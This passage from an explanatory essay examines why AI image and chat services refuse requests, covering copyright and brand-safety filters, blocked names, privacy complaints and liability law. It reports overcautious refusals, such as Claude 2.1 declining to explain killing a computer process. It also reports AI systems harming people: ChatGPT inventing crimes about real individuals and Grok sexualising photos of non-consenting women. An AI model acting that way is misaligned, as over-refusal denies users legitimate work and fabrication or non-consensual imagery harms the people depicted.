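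The wording of the prompts also matters. Someone who types "ice queen with a blonde braid" is asking for Elsa without naming her, so if Elsa appears, the test mainly shows that blocking a list of names is a weak safeguard. If Elsa appears when someone types only "princess", the developer is much more clearly to blame, and the studios' comparison to a vending machine seems fair.

The percentages in VN.ai's report measure "brand safety", meaning whether a model puts famous characters into unsuitable scenes, such as violence or drug use. Midjourney did so for 37% of text prompts. MiniMax H3, a Chinese video model, did so in 55% of cases when it started from an image. Studios have commercial reasons to object to such scenes, but US copyright law does not give an owner a general right to have a character shown in a good light. A violent or drunken SpongeBob may be an infringing copy or a lawful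 joke, and both count as failures in a brand-safety score.

VN.ai has a commercial interest in alarming results. Its parent company, ARCOS Labs (2026), says it was founded "to stand on the side of creators and rights holders". It has supplied forensic reports to studios and talent agencies and is exploring trials with major studios. Still, other evidence is consistent with its results. Three of the models that Hoag and colleagues tested refused nothing, and TheWrap's reporter easily got Sora 2 to produce a dancing Godzilla after OpenAI had tightened its rules.

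Some of what rights holders object to is probably legal. ARCOS Labs traces its origin to March 2025, when AI pictures in the style of the Japanese animation house Studio Ghibli spread widely on social media. US copyright protects Ghibli's characters and drawings, but not a style. It also doesn't protect every character. Courts have protected Rocky, Godzilla, E.T. and James Bond, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), but in 2025 the Ninth Circuit denied protection to "Eleanor", the Ford Mustang in *Gone in 60 Seconds*. Eleanor's owner had to defend its copyright claim in court, whereas an AI company that receives a list of names can block them all without a court ruling on any of them.

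Even so, under-blocking is common on at least some services, and the complaints about it are often justified. To tell whether it is a larger problem than wrongful refusal, one would have to count both on the same set of requests, and VN.ai looked only for characters that got through. A service that relies on a crude list of blocked names can easily let many characters through and also refuse many legitimate requests.

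### Parody and the owner's permission

Critics object that no filter can reliably recognise parody or other fair use. Rights holders have a good first answer, which is that fair use is a defence for people who copy and doesn't oblige any company to copy for them. A parodist whom Midjourney turns away can still draw the picture by hand. But rights holders who give this answer concede that if the picture would have been lawful, the law did not require the company to refuse it, though the company may be free to do so.

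Licences are a more practical solution. If Disney licenses Elsa to an image generator, a parent can make an Elsa birthday card and Disney gets paid, without anyone having to work out whether the card is fair use. After the Sora launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that many rights holders were excited about "interactive fan fiction" and suggested sharing revenue with them. Disney later licensed characters to OpenAI. Small owners may find such deals harder to get, and Brooklyn Law School's *When AI Draws Batman* warns that those without the leverage to get one remain exposed.

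A licence is much less useful to a critic. Altman promised that owners could specify how their characters appear, "including not at all", and an owner is likely to use that power against people who want to mock it. Disney, for example, would happily license Elsa for a birthday card but has little reason to license her for a cartoon in which she freezes the wages of its theme-park staff.

In 1989 the rap group 2 Live Crew asked for permission to parody Roy Orbison's song "Oh, Pretty Woman" and offered to pay. The music publisher refused, the group released its parody anyway, and the publisher sued. In 1994 the US Supreme Court held that a commercial parody can be fair use, and that fair use needs no permission. It also observed that copyright owners seldom license attacks on their own work, so an unlicensed parody doesn't deprive them of a real market.

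2 Live Crew could ignore the publisher's refusal because the group was able to record the song itself. But if an image generator draws only what Disney has licensed, someone who depends on it can't make a parody that Disney refuses to license. Disney then doesn't have to sue, and no court considers whether the parody would have been fair use. Studios could avoid this by agreeing to licences that let users decide whether to make parodies and let owners complain afterwards. But an owner that pays for brand-safety reports probably wants to block parodies in advance, since many of them show a beloved character behaving badly.

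## The view that developers, governments and users matter more than rights holders

A third view holds that copyright complaints explain only a small part of what generative models refuse. It also holds that AI companies refuse most dangerous requests on their own judgement. The outsiders who have forced changes include a mayor, a payment company, a senator and several governments, none of which had a copyright at stake. Critics of filters and rights holders, by contrast, both treat copyright complaints as important, though they disagree about whether those complaints make AI companies refuse too much.

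### Refusals that no outsider demanded

AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, sorts harmful answers into twelve categories, including indiscriminate weapons, violent crime, hate and self-harm. Intellectual property is one of the twelve, and privacy and defamation are two more. The list is only a rough guide to what models refuse, because it doesn't show how often people make each kind of request. An image generator probably gets far more requests for Disney's Elsa than requests related to nerve gas.

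Weapons are the clearest case of a developer acting on its own judgement. In May 2025 Anthropic added filters to its Claude Opus 4 model to block help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, although no victim had complained and the company was not yet sure the model was capable enough to need them. Similarly, OpenAI told Canadian privacy regulators that it had trained its early ChatGPT models to withhold private or sensitive facts about people, even facts a search engine would find.

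It is less clear whether complaints shaped refusals about self-harm. ChatGPT discouraged suicide long before anyone sued over it. But in August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI, and three weeks later its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would not discuss suicide with teenagers even in fiction. A developer's own judgement can also include a guess about who will sue. The many refusals unrelated to copyright therefore support the claim that rights holders play a small part, but they don't show that complaints in general play a small part.

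### The names ChatGPT would not write

In late November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT broke off with an error message whenever the name "David Mayer" came up. They soon found other names that did the same. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) lists five that still stopped the chatbot in early December: Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza. Programmers who used OpenAI's models directly had no trouble with these names, so the cause was a filter around ChatGPT, not the models' training.

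Hood's case is the best documented. ChatGPT had told people that Hood, an Australian mayor, went to prison for bribery, when he had reported the bribery to the authorities. On 21 March 2023 his lawyers gave OpenAI 28 days to fix the false claim, according to ThePrint. Ars Technica reports that OpenAI agreed to filter out the false statements within that deadline. But in The Courier's *Hepburn Shire mayor Brian Hood drops lawsuit against tech giant*, Hood says that OpenAI ignored the letter, then answered aggressively and pointed to its disclaimer, while he took the story to the press. OpenAI later changed the newer version of ChatGPT to describe his role correctly and made the older one return an error message. A reader had noticed that message about a month after Hood's threat, according to Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names*.

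Hood never sued. He said a case would have cost him tens of thousands of dollars, and OpenAI's changes had reduced the damages he could expect to win. The block therefore helped OpenAI as well as Hood.

The earlier cost argument would lead us to expect this for a name that few people ask about. Suppose users ask ChatGPT about Hood 10,000 times a year and each answer is worth five cents to OpenAI. Refusing them all would cost OpenAI $500. If defending a defamation case would cost $500,000, a one-in-1,000 chance of a lawsuit is enough to justify the block. Techdirt calls such blocks perhaps "the least costly way" for AI companies to avoid nuisance threats.

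The other names are weaker evidence. Ars Technica infers that complaints about false statements probably explain them too, but Techdirt reasonably objects that this is speculation. Turley, a law professor, had written publicly about ChatGPT inventing a sexual harassment scandal involving him, but he said that he had not sued and that OpenAI had never contacted him. Scorza had explained on social media how people could use European privacy law to make OpenAI delete their data. Mind Matters notes that he also sat on the board of Italy's data protection authority, so he was not a typical member of the public. Zittrain, who studies internet governance, had not asked for his name to be blocked and didn't know why it was. Nobody seems to know why Faber was on the list.

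OpenAI blamed the David Mayer block on a tool that had flagged the name by mistake, and it removed the block within days. Until then, the block affected everyone called David Mayer. Ars Technica gives the example of a teacher who could not have used ChatGPT to sort a class list because a pupil had that name. The engineer Riley Goodside showed that someone could stop another person's chat by hiding the name in faint type inside an image.

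Suing OpenAI did not guarantee that ChatGPT would block a person's name. Mark Walters, an American radio host, sued the company in 2023 over a false accusation that ChatGPT had produced, but when Ars Technica tested his name the next year, the chatbot wrote it. Walters later lost. Tedone (2026), in *One year on, what Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations*, explains that the only person who received the statement had seen several warnings about errors and worked out that it was false before acting on it. Walters also could not show recoverable damages. His case complicates the cost argument, since he made OpenAI pay to defend a lawsuit, while Hood only threatened one. But once Walters had sued, OpenAI had to pay its lawyers whether or not it blocked his name, and it may have expected to win under US law.

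### Complaints under privacy law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to keep personal data accurate and lets people demand its correction or deletion. The Austrian privacy group noyb has filed two GDPR complaints against OpenAI. The first, in April 2024, concerned a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT got wrong. OpenAI replied that it could not correct the date, only block it on certain prompts, according to noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025).

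noyb filed its second complaint in March 2025 on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian whom ChatGPT had falsely described as convicted of murdering two of his children. The invented story included his real home town and the correct number and sex of his children. It was the worst falsehood in these cases, but ChatGPT had stopped repeating it before noyb complained because of a general product improvement: OpenAI had connected the chatbot to web search. noyb still wants an order to delete the false output and adjust the model, because it believes the false data may remain in the model.

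Neither complaint has produced a known ruling. Austria's authority tried to broker a settlement in the first case, then decided that it was not solely responsible for the case. By January 2025 the file was with a complaints unit in Ireland, where OpenAI has its main European establishment. The log in noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC* still showed the complaint as pending after 19 months. Ireland has also taken the lead on Holmen's complaint, which noyb listed as pending after 20 months.

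Italy's regulator was much more aggressive and fined OpenAI €15 million. An Italian court annulled the fine because Ireland had become the responsible authority in February 2024, before Italy finished its decision. The court decided the case on the first of OpenAI's ten grounds of appeal, as PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* explains, and left open whether OpenAI had broken the privacy rules.

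A Canadian case is better evidence that a privacy complaint can change refusals, although the case took three years. In April 2023 one person complained that OpenAI had used their personal information without consent. The federal privacy commissioner closed that complaint a month later and opened a wider investigation with three provincial regulators. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026) summarises their May 2026 findings, which describe how OpenAI handles requests like those of Hood and Scorza.

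If someone asks for a correction, OpenAI first checks that the information concerns that person and that ChatGPT got it wrong. If it can't fix the error, it adds the person's details to a "blocklist". It does the same for deletion requests, saying it cannot make a trained model forget one person. People with common names may fail the first check, since OpenAI can't always tell whose data it has.

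During the Canadian regulators' investigation, OpenAI developed a way to block a single detail about a public figure while still answering other questions about them. That would suit the person whose date of birth was wrong much better than a block on their whole name. OpenAI also promised the regulators that within six months it would test refusing to give the names and birth dates of public figures' young relatives, even when they appear on a current web page. OpenAI disputed most of the regulators' findings, and it may have wanted the narrower block anyway, because a chatbot that can't discuss a mayor at all is a worse product.

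### Sexual images and Grok

In January 2026 governments got xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, to act within days. Users of its chatbot, Grok, had been turning photographs of women, and some of children, into sexualised pictures and posting them on X. Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, contacted X on 5 January and gave it until 9 January to explain itself. By 6 January, *Elon Musk's Grok chatbot draws global backlash for generating sexualized images* (Chan, 2026) was describing a backlash from governments around the world. xAI replied to journalists with "legacy media lies".

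xAI first limited image generation on X to paying subscribers. Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok altogether, and on 12 January Ofcom (2026) opened a formal investigation, which can end in a fine of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. California's attorney general announced another investigation on 14 January. That same day X said that the Grok account would no longer edit pictures of real people into revealing clothing. It also promised to "geoblock" the creation of such pictures where they are illegal, in a statement quoted in The Star's *Musk's Grok barred from undressing images after global backlash* (2026). This second measure follows the legal threat closely, since the same picture is just as humiliating in a country that hasn't banned it.

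The announcement overstated the change. The Associated Press found the next morning that free users could still edit images through other parts of X and through Grok's own website and app, according to PBS's *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal* (2026). Nine Reuters reporters then uploaded clothed photographs of themselves and each other and asked Grok for sexualised versions, often explaining that the person had not agreed. Grok complied with 45 of 55 prompts in mid-January and 29 of 43 at the end of the month, according to Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*. The drop from 82% to 67% could be chance in tests this small. Grok called the request inappropriate in only seven cases. Reuters did find that Grok's public account was no longer producing such images in large numbers, so X had mainly fixed Grok's public output.

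Grok still complied most of the time while under pressure from several governments, whereas ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama, which had no comparable scandal, declined every one of the same or nearly identical prompts. This is the best evidence in these cases that the developer's own choice can matter more than complaints.

The US had already passed a law on such images, the Take It Down Act of May 2025, after teenage victims of AI-generated nudes campaigned for it. The law makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI fakes. Since May 2026 it has also required platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. Like section 512, this is a notice-and-takedown system, but it has no counter-notice for uploaders. The Act covers published images and doesn't directly require a model to refuse to make them. Reuters had not asked for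 full nudity or explicit sex acts, which the Act could cover.

Ofcom has not yet carried out its threat against X. Its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) reports that the regulator dropped the child-protection part of the case in October 2026, after X had fixed a separate fault in its age checks. By then Ofcom had still not issued even a provisional finding on illegal content. X changed its rules without losing the case, much as YouTube built Content ID without losing to Viacom.

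### A payment company and a senator

Civitai is a website where people share image models, including small ones that reproduce a particular person's face. Users had made many of these to produce pornography of people who had not consented. In spring 2025 Civitai's payment processor objected. Civitai banned several kinds of sexual content and barred users from earning money with real people's faces, but the processor stopped handling its payments anyway.

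On 22 May, within days of learning that it would lose card payments, Civitai announced that it would remove every model and image of a real person. Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025) calls this "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners" and sets a deadline that same week. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reports that new laws in the US and Europe also played a part.

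The ban covered family-friendly pictures and public figures, so it prohibited a portrait of a president in a suit as well as pornography. Few copyright owners have caused over-blocking on this scale, and it came from companies whose own rights nobody had infringed. A payment processor can stop a website's income immediately, without persuading a judge or waiting for a regulator, and the website can't easily replace that income. But the ban affected only Civitai. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes how users saved the models and uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, a larger site for sharing AI models.

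Senator Marsha Blackburn, a sponsor of the NO FAKES Act, got an even quicker response from Google. On 30 October 2025 she wrote to Google's chief executive that Gemma, a family of small models, had invented a rape accusation against her. Within about two days Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, its website for trying out models. Google said it had never meant Gemma to be a consumer tool for factual questions.

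Hood waited weeks for a similar correction, and Walters never got one. Unlike them, a senator can call hearings and write laws, although Google may also have found it easy to remove a little-used option from one website. Google did not train Gemma to refuse questions about Blackburn, and developers could still download the model or use it through Google's API. Everyone who had used Gemma on AI Studio for harmless purposes also lost access to it there.

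### Users who want fewer refusals

Users also complain about refusals, and they usually want fewer. In late 2023, users shared an example of Anthropic's Claude 2.1 refusing to explain how to "kill" a process on a computer, an ordinary programming task. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it admitted that earlier models had often refused unnecessarily and said the new ones would do so less often.

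In February 2025, OpenAI loosened its guidelines to say that ChatGPT should be willing to discuss any topic in some form. It also removed some of the warnings ChatGPT attached to users' messages. In October that year, less than two months after the Raine family sued, Altman wrote that the company had made ChatGPT restrictive out of caution about mental health. He acknowledged that this made it less useful to many people who had no mental health problems, and promised to relax the restrictions for adults.

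It is difficult to say how much the complaints contributed, because no single user caused these changes and there is no letter or deadline to compare with the date of a new rule. Developers also had their own reason to want better models, since a model that understands what "kill" means in programming is more competent. But the announcements weaken the claim that refusal rules only get tighter. They are also what one would expect if AI companies fear losing customers to less restrictive rivals.

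### What the successful complainants had in common

| Complainant | Route | What changed | How quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brian Hood | Lawyer's letter and press coverage | ChatGPT corrected its answer in one version and returned an error in another | About a month or two |
| Mark Walters | Defamation lawsuit | No block on his name, and he lost | No change |
| noyb | Two complaints to European regulators | No ruling; web search had already fixed Holmen's problem | Pending after 19 and 20 months |
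| Canadian regulators | Investigation begun after one person's complaint | Narrower blocks for public figures; a promised refusal about their young relatives | About three years |
| Governments, over Grok | Investigations, threatened fines and national bans | Partial limits on sexualised pictures | Nine days after Ofcom first contacted X |
| Civitai's payment processor | Cutting off card payments | Removal of all models and images of real people | Days |
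| Marsha Blackburn | Letter to Google's chief executive | Google withdrew Gemma from one website | About two days |
| Users | Public complaints and the option to leave | Announcements of fewer refusals | Months, with no clear starting date |

Companies changed fastest when the complainant could quickly hurt them, which explains the order of the changes much better than the seriousness of the harm does. Civitai was about to lose its card payments, and X faced national bans and large fines. Blackburn could use her position in Congress against Google. noyb had perhaps the most sympathetic client, a father whom ChatGPT had called a child murderer, but it depended on regulators who took years.

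Developers also give in more readily when doing so costs them little. OpenAI could block Hood's name at almost no expense, so a letter was enough. xAI had been selling a "spicy mode", and it accepted even a partial restriction only after several governments put pressure on it.

This supports the cost argument behind the first view, that companies refuse when answering becomes too expensive. But it contradicts the idea that copyright owners have unique power over AI companies. Midjourney was still reproducing Hollywood characters more than a year after Disney and Universal sued it. Copyright owners have succeeded quickly in other cases, as when OpenAI restricted Sora 2 within days of its launch. On this evidence, they are one powerful group among several. They may still be able to ask for more at once, since a studio can send a list of hundreds of characters, whereas Hood wanted one false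 story corrected.

Any such comparison has a serious selection problem, because failed complaints are seldom reported. Suppose 1,000 people complain to an AI company and 20 of them get a change. If journalists cover half of the successes but only one in 100 of the failures, readers will see 10 successes and about 10 failures. They would conclude that complaining works half the time, when it works 2% of the time. Journalists covered Hood because he was about to bring the first defamation case over ChatGPT, and a later mayor with the same grievance would get less attention. France's privacy regulator alone received at least five complaints about ChatGPT, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum, and most people have never heard of any of them.

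Successes can stay hidden as well. If OpenAI quietly adds a private person to its blocklist, only someone who happens to ask about that person will notice. Users found the five names of 2024 by testing people they had heard of, a method unlikely to find private people. The public cases therefore show that complaints sometimes work and roughly how fast, but not how often, or whether ordinary people succeed less often than mayors and senators. Answering those questions would require the companies' own records of requests.

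## Do AI developers face the same legal pressure as upload platforms?

YouTube launched Content ID while Viacom was suing it for $1 billion. Critics who expect AI companies to follow the same path assume those companies face a comparable legal threat. The threat is greater in one respect, because an AI company's own software produces the disputed picture or text, and the company has usually copied the original to train its model. But in 2026 the US Supreme Court made it much harder to hold any company liable for what its customers do.

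### Storage at the direction of a user

Section 512(c) protects a site from damages for infringement "by reason of the storage at the direction of a user". That describes a host like YouTube, which only stores what users upload. Disney's complaint about an AI picture of Elsa concerns generating the picture, which happens before anyone stores it.

Ben Anderson, who studied the problem as a law student at New York University, thinks some generative services might still qualify for legal protection, because they keep the picture in the user's chat history and courts have read the section generously. But he expects a copyright owner like Disney would get almost nothing in return. A site must have a policy of removing repeat infringers, but people can use ChatGPT and Gemini without an account. A takedown notice normally gives the address of the offending file, but only the user can see the chat.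 By the time Disney finds the picture, it is probably on a social media site, and Disney will send its notice there.

Whether AI developers face the same legal pressure as upload platforms appears to be unsettled. YouTube can protect itself against a claim over a particular video by taking the video down, but an AI company has no equivalent step that would reliably protect it, however many requests it refuses.

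### Who makes the copy?

Copyright law distinguishes *direct infringement*, which is making or distributing a copy without permission, from *secondary liability*, which is responsibility for someone else's infringement. A direct infringer is liable even if it didn't know the work was protected. Secondary liability has two main forms. A company is *vicariously* liable if it profits directly from an infringement that it has the right and ability to stop. For *contributory* liability, many courts used to require only that the company knew about the infringement and materially contributed to it.

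The Supreme Court narrowed contributory liability for copyright infringement on 25 March 2026, in *Cox v. Sony*. Record companies had won a $1 billion verdict against Cox, an internet provider that kept serving customers after repeated reports that they were downloading music illegally. The justices unanimously reversed it. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) explains that a company is now liable only if it intended its service to be used for infringement, and that knowing some customers will infringe is no longer enough. A claimant can prove intent by showing that the company encouraged infringement or offered a service tailored to it.

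The ruling soon affected AI cases. The New York Times and the Daily News accused OpenAI of materially contributing to infringement by ChatGPT's users, and a judge let that claim proceed in 2025. The newspapers dropped it after *Cox*. The judge then dismissed it permanently and refused to let them add new contributory claims against Microsoft, according to *Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim* (2026), a post on the litigation blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World. *Cox Communications decision continues to wipe out contributory infringement claims* (2026), from the same blog, predicts that most other plaintiffs will drop such claims or lose them. Plaintiffs can still claim that a company intentionally promotes infringement, but they need evidence that it does.

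Vicarious liability also remains possible. The appeals court in *Cox* rejected it because Cox charged a flat monthly fee regardless of what its customers downloaded, and the Supreme Court left that ruling in place. A chatbot subscription looks similar, but a company that charges programmers for each piece of text its model generates earns more when somebody requests a song. Other courts ask whether infringing material attracts customers, and Sora 2's early popularity suggests that famous characters can attract them.

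This makes direct infringement the crucial question. In 2008 the federal appeals court in New York held that when a customer pressed "record" on a cable company's remote video recorder, the customer made the copy, not the company. AI companies would like the same rule to apply to prompts, and Anderson thinks they probably lack the deliberate involvement that direct infringement requires. The comparison fits best when a user pastes in a picture of Elsa and asks for a copy, but it fits poorly when a character appears unrequested, as the studios allege happens with Midjourney.

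Some invented numbers show how much depends on this. Let *q* be the chance that a court treats the developer as the direct infringer of an infringing output, and *s* the chance that it holds the developer secondarily liable if not. The total chance of liability is

*q* + (1 − *q*) × *s*

If *Cox* cut *s* from 50% to 10%, the developer's chance of liability would fall from 55% to 19% when *q* is 10%, but only from 95% to 91% when *q* is 90%. *Cox* therefore helps a developer much more if judges see the user, rather than the developer, as the copier.

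### When a lyric filter became evidence

Universal, Concord and other music publishers sued Anthropic in October 2023 because its chatbot, Claude, had reproduced their song lyrics. Anthropic answered that it had always had *guardrails*, its term for filters and other safeguards, to prevent this. The case has since tested many of the ways such safeguards can help or hurt the company that builds them.

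In January 2025 the judge, Eumi Lee, approved a partial agreement. Engadget's *Anthropic might get to use Universal Music Group's lyrics after all* reports that Anthropic promised to keep its existing lyric guardrails. Anthropic also promised to apply similar ones to new models. The publishers may notify Anthropic in writing when the guardrails fail, and Anthropic must then investigate and either explain how it will fix the problem or state that it won't. This resembles a private notice procedure, except that the publishers complain about what a model might generate next, and no user can send a counter-notice. The agreement covers the reproduction of lyrics "in whole or in part" and makes no explicit exception for a critic who wants to quote two lines.

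Two months later Lee dismissed the publishers' secondary claims because they had not shown that any actual user had infringed. She let them revise the claims, and that October she allowed the new version to proceed. According to Law360's *Music Publishers Can Pursue Copyright Suit Against Anthropic*, she was persuaded partly by the argument that Anthropic had installed its guardrails before the lawsuit, which suggested that it knew users were asking for lyrics. On that reasoning, an early filter can be used as evidence against the company that built it.

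*Cox* removed most of this difficulty, since knowledge alone no longer creates contributory liability. The publishers dropped both secondary claims in April 2026, less than a month after the ruling and the night before Anthropic filed its own request for summary judgment (PayAuthors, *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers*, 2026). A filter may now be more useful to the defence, as evidence that the company did not want its users to infringe. When the Supreme Court ruled against the file-sharing company Grokster in 2005, it treated the lack of a filter as one sign of bad intent, but said this would not be enough without other evidence.

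The publishers still accuse Anthropic of direct infringement, and they want Lee to rule that both the training and Claude's outputs infringed the lyrics of 499 songs, according to PayAuthors' *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics* (2026). Statutory damages on that many works could range from about $374,000 to $75 million. Anthropic replies that whoever types the prompt is the direct infringer, and that the publishers' own agents prompted many of the outputs in dispute. If the agents did prompt them, those outputs are weak evidence of how often ordinary users received lyrics.

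Lee does not appear to have ruled yet. At a hearing in October 2026, she suggested that "mash-up" lyrics might be fair use, according to Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*. Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'* reports that at a later hearing she called Anthropic's fair use arguments "slippery" and complained that she could not get clear answers about the categories of outputs at issue. A filter has to sort those outputs in a fraction of a second.

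The publishers have also sued Anthropic and its chief executive over more than 20,000 songs. A judge dismissed those claims in early November but let the publishers amend them, according to Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*. The dismissal hardly removes the threat, since the maximum statutory damages for 20,000 works would be $3 billion.

### Filters as a defence for training

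An upload platform needs a filter only to deal with infringing uploads, but an AI company can also use one to defend the training of its model, which is often more valuable to protect.

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a group of authors sued over books that Anthropic had used to train Claude. Judge William Alsup ruled in June 2025 that the training was fair use, even if the model had memorised much of the books. He noted that Anthropic had put software between Claude and its users to block infringing text, and compared it to Google Books' limits on the snippets people can read. Alsup wrote that the authors "would have a different case" if Claude had given users infringing copies, which they had not alleged.

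He did not decide that a filter is necessary or sufficient for fair use. He also held that Anthropic had no right to build a permanent library from pirated copies. Anthropic settled that part for $1.5 billion, and the court gave the settlement final approval in July 2026. The authors receive about $3,000 per work, but they gave up only claims over past acquisition and copying. As the Authors Guild's *Court grants final approval Anthropic copyright settlement* points out, they can still sue over outputs, and those are the claims that Anthropic's filters are supposed to prevent.

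The US Copyright Office gave developers similar encouragement in the pre-publication version of its report on AI training, released on 9 May 2025. One of the four factors in fair use is how much of a work the copier uses. AI developers usually copy whole works, which counts against them, but the Office concluded that this may count less heavily if effective limits stop the model from reproducing protected material for users. Company lawyers have good reason to take the report seriously, although it doesn't bind any court and the White House dismissed the Office's director, Shira Perlmutter, the day after its release.

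PayAuthors' *Publishers answer that Anthropic's own claim it does not need their lyrics* (2026) reports that, in their latest brief, the music publishers argue Claude's lyric outputs show why Anthropic copied the lyrics. On this argument, any lyrics a model outputs could be evidence against the whole model.

That could make a single leak cost a developer far more than the damages for the song. Suppose losing a training case would cost a developer $1 billion, and an embarrassing leak raises its chance of losing by one percentage point. The leak then has an expected cost of $10 million, more than 60 times the maximum statutory award for one song. YouTube had no comparable worry, because a pirated clip might bring a claim for that clip but could not make the rest of YouTube's software unlawful. The size of the effect is guesswork, but any added risk of losing a training case gives AI companies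 a reason to refuse even lyrics requests that would probably be lawful.

### A German birthday song

German judges have gone further than any American court so far. GEMA, which collects royalties for composers and lyricists, sued OpenAI over nine songs whose lyrics ChatGPT could reproduce. On 11 November 2025, a regional court in Munich found that OpenAI had infringed the copyright in all nine.

The Munich court held OpenAI, rather than the user, responsible for the outputs because simple prompts had produced the lyrics. It also held that the memorised lyrics inside the model were unlawful copies. This second finding conflicts with *Bartz*, where memorisation did not count against the developer as long as the model did not output the text. Under the Munich ruling, an output filter can address liability for the outputs but not for the copies inside the model.

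A filter may be the main thing a developer can add to an existing model, though. The California Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence and Copyright* (2025), a background paper by committee staff, notes that there seems to be no practical way to remove a specific work from a trained model. The law firm Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* lists output filters, licences and retraining among the likely ways to comply.

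OpenAI appealed in early December 2025, according to the law firm MME (2026), and Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI* lists the case as pending before Munich's higher regional court. If the judgment stands, it will give owners of song lyrics a stronger claim against ChatGPT in Germany than Viacom established against YouTube in the United States.

### A contact point for owners

The European Union has also written a complaint procedure for AI developers. Its AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with copyright law. In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice that gives them one way to show that they comply. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed it. Meta refused, and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, so both must show in some other way that they comply with the copyright rules.

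Two promises in the copyright chapter are relevant to refusals. Signatories will use "appropriate and proportionate technical safeguards" to stop their models from reproducing protected training content in an infringing way, and they will forbid infringing uses in their terms. The final wording is narrower than the draft De Cock objected to and does not require developers to prevent lawful quotation or parody.

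Signatories must also name a contact point for rights holders and let them submit complaints electronically. A rights holder or a collecting society like GEMA can complain that a company is breaking the promises in the chapter. The complaint must be precise and supported by evidence. The company must handle it diligently and within a reasonable time, unless it is plainly unfounded or repeats an earlier one. The code sets no fixed deadline and doesn't require the company to block a work just because somebody asks.

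Users whose requests are refused get nothing equivalent. A German parent whose chatbot won't write a parody of a birthday song has no contact point under the chapter and no right to an explanation. An uploader in the same position could use the complaint procedure and human review that Article 17 requires. The EU's Digital Services Act gives users further rights when a service removes or restricts material they have posted, but those rights are hard to apply to a picture the service never made. The code forbids neither broader filters nor unexplained refusals, so a signatory that wants to avoid complaints can block more requests without saying why.

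### Faces and voices

Copyright doesn't protect actors' faces and voices. The NO FAKES Act would create a national right against unauthorised *digital replicas*, which are highly realistic computer-made versions of a person's voice or appearance. In June 2026 the bill was approaching a Senate committee vote, after which it would still have needed to pass both chambers.

Under the version introduced in April 2025, a person who finds such a replica online can send the site a notice. To keep its protection from liability, the site must remove the replica as soon as is practical and keep matching copies from coming back. The bill has no ordinary counter-notice, so an uploader who thinks the notice is wrong has 14 days to sue the sender, which is much harder than filling in a form under section 512. The bill exempts parody, criticism and news reporting, but an exempt video can still be removed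 if nobody recognises that the exemption applies.

This procedure covers posted replicas, so it would affect what image generators refuse only indirectly, probably through companies that both generate and host replicas. Sora 2 users, for example, can make and share videos in the same app, so OpenAI would receive the notices for shared videos. Refusing to generate an actor's face would be easier than repeatedly removing videos that show it. A company that offers only a private chatbot would have less reason to change what its model refuses.

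### Liability for a badly designed model

Anderson would replace the existing test for contributory liability with one borrowed from the law on defective products. In a 1984 case about video recorders, the Supreme Court ruled that a company is not liable merely for selling a product that has substantial lawful uses. Almost every general AI model has such uses. Anderson thinks this rule lets developers ignore safeguards they could easily afford, while the law on vicarious liability can punish developers who keep more control over their users.

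Anderson starts from a proposal by the law professors Peter Menell and David Nimmer. A court would ask whether a better design was feasible when the company released its product, and whether the harm that design would have prevented outweighs the usefulness it would have removed. Anderson adds the company's conduct after release, because an AI service keeps changing. Judges could consider whether the developer filters prompts and outputs, bars repeat infringers, and hires testers to attack its safeguards. They might even count obstructing outside research against a company. In one version, Congress would also shield developers who meet the standard from vicarious liability.

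Weighing harm against usefulness could protect users if courts take it seriously. Suppose 1,000 people ask for a studio's character, and 100 of the pictures would infringe. Each infringing picture costs the studio $5, and each lawful one is worth $1 to the user. Blocking the character's name prevents $500 of harm but destroys $900 of value, so a developer could reasonably decline. A better filter that stops 80 infringing pictures and wrongly refuses 45 lawful ones prevents $400 of harm at a cost of $45, so refusing to install it would look unreasonable.

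Anderson's rule would therefore count the user's benefit, which a company interested only in profit ignores. But the good practices he lists are all ways to prevent infringement, and he doesn't suggest measuring wrongful refusals. The court would see the studio's evidence of its losses but wouldn't hear from the 45 disappointed users. Developers might reasonably conclude that nobody will ever sue them for refusing too much.

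Anderson admits that the standard could discourage AI development, and that judges would struggle to work out which safeguards were available at a given time because developers keep so much secret. He thought judges were more likely than Congress to adopt his test, but he was analysing the law before *Cox*. The Supreme Court has since confined contributory liability to encouraging infringement and tailoring a service to it, so Congress, rather than the lower courts, would now have to add a third ground for bad design.

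### Which outputs carry the greatest risk

Legal pressure on AI developers is probably strongest over memorised text, especially song lyrics. A claimant can prove copying by comparing the model's output with the original. A German court has already found infringement, and Anthropic is bound by a court-approved agreement to keep its lyric filters. For this material, the pressure is at least as strong as it was on YouTube, which could rely on section 512.

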